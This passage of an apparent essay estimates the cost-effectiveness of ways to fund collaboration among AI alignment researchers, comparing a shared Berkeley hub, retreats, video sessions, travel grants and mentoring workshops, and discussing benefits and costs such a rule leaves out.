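The $7.6 million figure is doubtful. The size of a later grant shows what another funder was willing to spend, not what the research achieved, and Manifund chose the example because it was a success. But an important alignment result could also be worth far more. V has the widest range of defensible values of any term in the rule, so people who agree on every study of meetings can still disagree about whether to hold one.

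### A hub for 20 groups

A hub's new collaborations have to be counted per year. A hub with twenty groups has 190 pairs of groups. If sharing a building raises a pair's chance of writing a paper together in any year by 1.46 percentage points, as it did for the relocated Paris laboratories, the hub adds about 2.8 collaborating pairs a year. Few of them would appear in the first two years.

The cost of a hub depends mostly on where the groups are now. Suppose they have 200 people in all, about as many as use Constellation in a week, according to its 2026 job advertisement *Talent Mobilization Program Coordinator*. If they already rent separate offices in Berkeley, moving into one building need not raise their rent. The extra cost might be $500,000 a year for staff to run it, or $180,000 per extra collaborating pair.

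Bringing the same 200 people from cheaper cities costs far more.

| Extra cost per year | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 150 square feet each at $3.50 a month, half that elsewhere | $0.63 million |
| Higher pay | $20,000 each for living costs | $4.00 million |
| Moving | $10,000 each, spread over five years | $0.40 million |
| Staff | As above | $0.50 million |
| Total | | $5.53 million |

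The rent is in line with what Berkeley landlords asked in 2023, but the other figures are guesses. On these assumptions, each extra pair costs $2 million. Rent is about a ninth of the total, so a funder who offers free desks pays for only a small part of what a move costs the people who move.

The number of collaborations is even less certain than the cost, because the Paris figure is for pairs of laboratories. The MIT figure is for pairs of individuals, and was 0.2 percentage points a year. With ten people in each group, the hub has 19,000 pairs of people from different groups. At the MIT rate, it would add 38 collaborating pairs a year, which would cost $146,000 each if everyone moves to Berkeley and $13,000 each if they are already there.

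Part of the gap comes from different ways of counting collaborations. A paper by three people from each of two groups counts as one collaboration under the Paris method and nine under the MIT method. So a funder should compare costs only between estimates that count collaborations the same way, and should be wary of anyone who quotes a single figure for a hub's cost per collaboration.

Whichever count is right, moving groups already in a city into one building looks about ten times cheaper per collaboration than bringing groups to that city. The case for asking a group to move from another country therefore has to rest mainly on other benefits, such as access to an AI company's models or staff.

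### Cheaper ways to add collaborations

The Harvard estimate comes from a single evening, so it is weak support for a four-day retreat. A funder could pay for a day of assigned conversations by video. Sixty people's time would cost $36,000, and the organisers perhaps another $6,000. If the effect were also 0.12 points, each extra pair would cost about $20,000, a fifth of the cost at the retreat. No trial has tested that assumption, but if it holds, the retreat would have to add more than five times as many collaborations as the video day to be better value.

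Travel grants suit people who already know whom they want to work with. After Southwest Airlines arrived, pairs of chemists wrote about 0.07 more joint papers a year and pairs of mathematicians about 0.014 more. If a funder pays $1,500 for a week's visit, and the visit adds as many joint papers as a year of cheaper fares, each extra paper costs about $21,000 at the chemists' rate and $107,000 at the mathematicians'. The mathematicians' rate is probably the better guide for alignment, because neither field needs shared laboratory equipment. The real cost may be lower, since a free trip should influence people more than a $40 saving on a ticket. It would be higher if most recipients would have travelled anyway, and a funder can reduce that risk by asking applicants about their existing travel budgets.

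Visits by newcomers have a different purpose. In December 2021 Lightcone brought about 60 students to Berkeley for two weeks to learn about alignment and meet people who worked on it. At $200 a day for the venue and $1,000 for flights and food, such a visit would now cost about $3,800 per student, less than a tenth of the cost of a MATS fellow. According to the application on Manifund, many of the students went on to work at organisations such as the UK's AI Security Institute and Open Philanthropy. But Lightcone had chosen the most promising students it could find through university groups, so some would surely have entered the field anyway, and without a comparison group we can't tell how many.

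Using a short meeting for mentoring is better tested. A two-day workshop for 48 junior and 12 senior researchers, in groups of five, with each junior circulating a draft beforehand, would cost $126,000 at the same prices. If each junior then wrote 1.6 more papers over the next several years, as the women economists in the CeMENT trial did, the workshop would add 77 papers at about $1,600 each. The effect may be smaller for alignment researchers, who are not competing for tenure in economics, but even a tenth of it would mean about $16,000 per paper.

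| Choice | Cost | Borrowed effect | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-day retreat for 60 | $222,000 | 2.1 extra pairs | $105,000 per pair |
| One day of assigned video sessions for 60 | $42,000 | 2.1 extra pairs | $20,000 per pair |
| One visit to an existing co-author | $1,500 | 0.014 to 0.07 extra papers | $21,000 to $107,000 per paper |
| Two-day mentoring workshop for 60 | $126,000 | 77 extra papers | $1,600 per paper |

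None of these figures is adjusted for displacement, and a pair that applies for a grant may never finish a paper. The mentoring workshop is so far ahead, though, that it would probably stay ahead after any reasonable correction. It can also be run as part of a retreat. An organiser who has already booked the venue could give two of the four days to reading and discussing junior researchers' drafts, at almost no extra cost.

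### Benefits that the rule leaves out

Stopping a bad project may be the most valuable result of a retreat. A participant who learns that an idea has already failed, and so avoids wasting three months on it, saves $37,500 at the salary assumed above. Six such cases among 60 people would pay for the retreat even if it led to no new collaborations. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Organisers could easily get a first estimate by asking participants, a few months later, what they had stopped working on and why.

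Meetings can also produce a new line of research. While at MATS, Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training, and then helped organise two conferences on the subject. MATS credits the conferences with producing the research agenda that Timaeus now follows. A count of new pairs of collaborators would include some of the resulting papers but would not show that they belong to a field that barely existed before.

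Counting collaborations also leaves out recruitment. In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 350 people, many of whom it thought were doing especially promising work on global catastrophic risks, about what had most influenced or helped them. About 70 put the Effective Altruism Global conferences and their regional versions among their top four influences. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.) Lightcone Infrastructure guesses that the conferences cost around $6 million a year in the period covered, or roughly $280,000 per mention. The figure for LessWrong and Lightcone's other work was about $150,000.

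Lightcone made this comparison in a fundraising appeal and warns that it is a strange way to use the survey. The conferences also serve people who work on global health and other causes, so attributing their whole cost to this group makes them look too expensive. The result is mainly a reason not to assume that newcomers need an event to find the field, since many evidently found it by reading.

Trust is even harder to price. Constellation argues in its advertisement that a workspace that operates continuously lets relationships develop over time, unlike a conference. That is plausible for people who may start an organisation together, and Marius Hobbhahn's account of how Apollo Research began supports it. Trust matters less for a three-month project that either partner can leave.

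### Costs that the rule leaves out

A change of direction can also be a mistake. If a retreat persuades ten researchers to spend a year on the same wrong approach, the loss is $1.5 million at the salary assumed above, nearly seven times the cost of the event. The rule would still count any joint papers they wrote as gains. A funder who gives a retreat credit for changing people's minds should allow for the risk that it changes them for the worse, especially when the speakers all come from the same few organisations.

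Newcomers take up established researchers' time. Lightcone found this at the shared office it ran in Berkeley from 2021. Experienced people felt overwhelmed whenever a programme brought in many newcomers, some of whom put them on a pedestal. At Lighthaven, Lightcone responded by housing events and fellowships in separate buildings around a shared courtyard. That may help, but it also reduces the contact that a hub exists to provide.

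Some people a programme trains will use their skills elsewhere. Lightcone also helped found a machine-learning boot camp for people interested in alignment, and says that some of its graduates went on to make AI systems more capable at major companies. Whether this is a drawback depends on one's view of those companies, but a funder of alignment research would want to know about it.

The value of s should also include the work lost by colleagues who were absent because they could not get a visa, could not leave their children for four days or were unknown to the organisers. An organiser who surveys only participants will miss this loss.

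The monetary cost of emissions is small compared with the retreat's other costs. If 20 of the 60 participants fly between London and San Francisco, each return trip adds two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and each tonne does $200 of damage, the damage totals $8,000. That would raise the cost of the retreat by less than 4 per cent.
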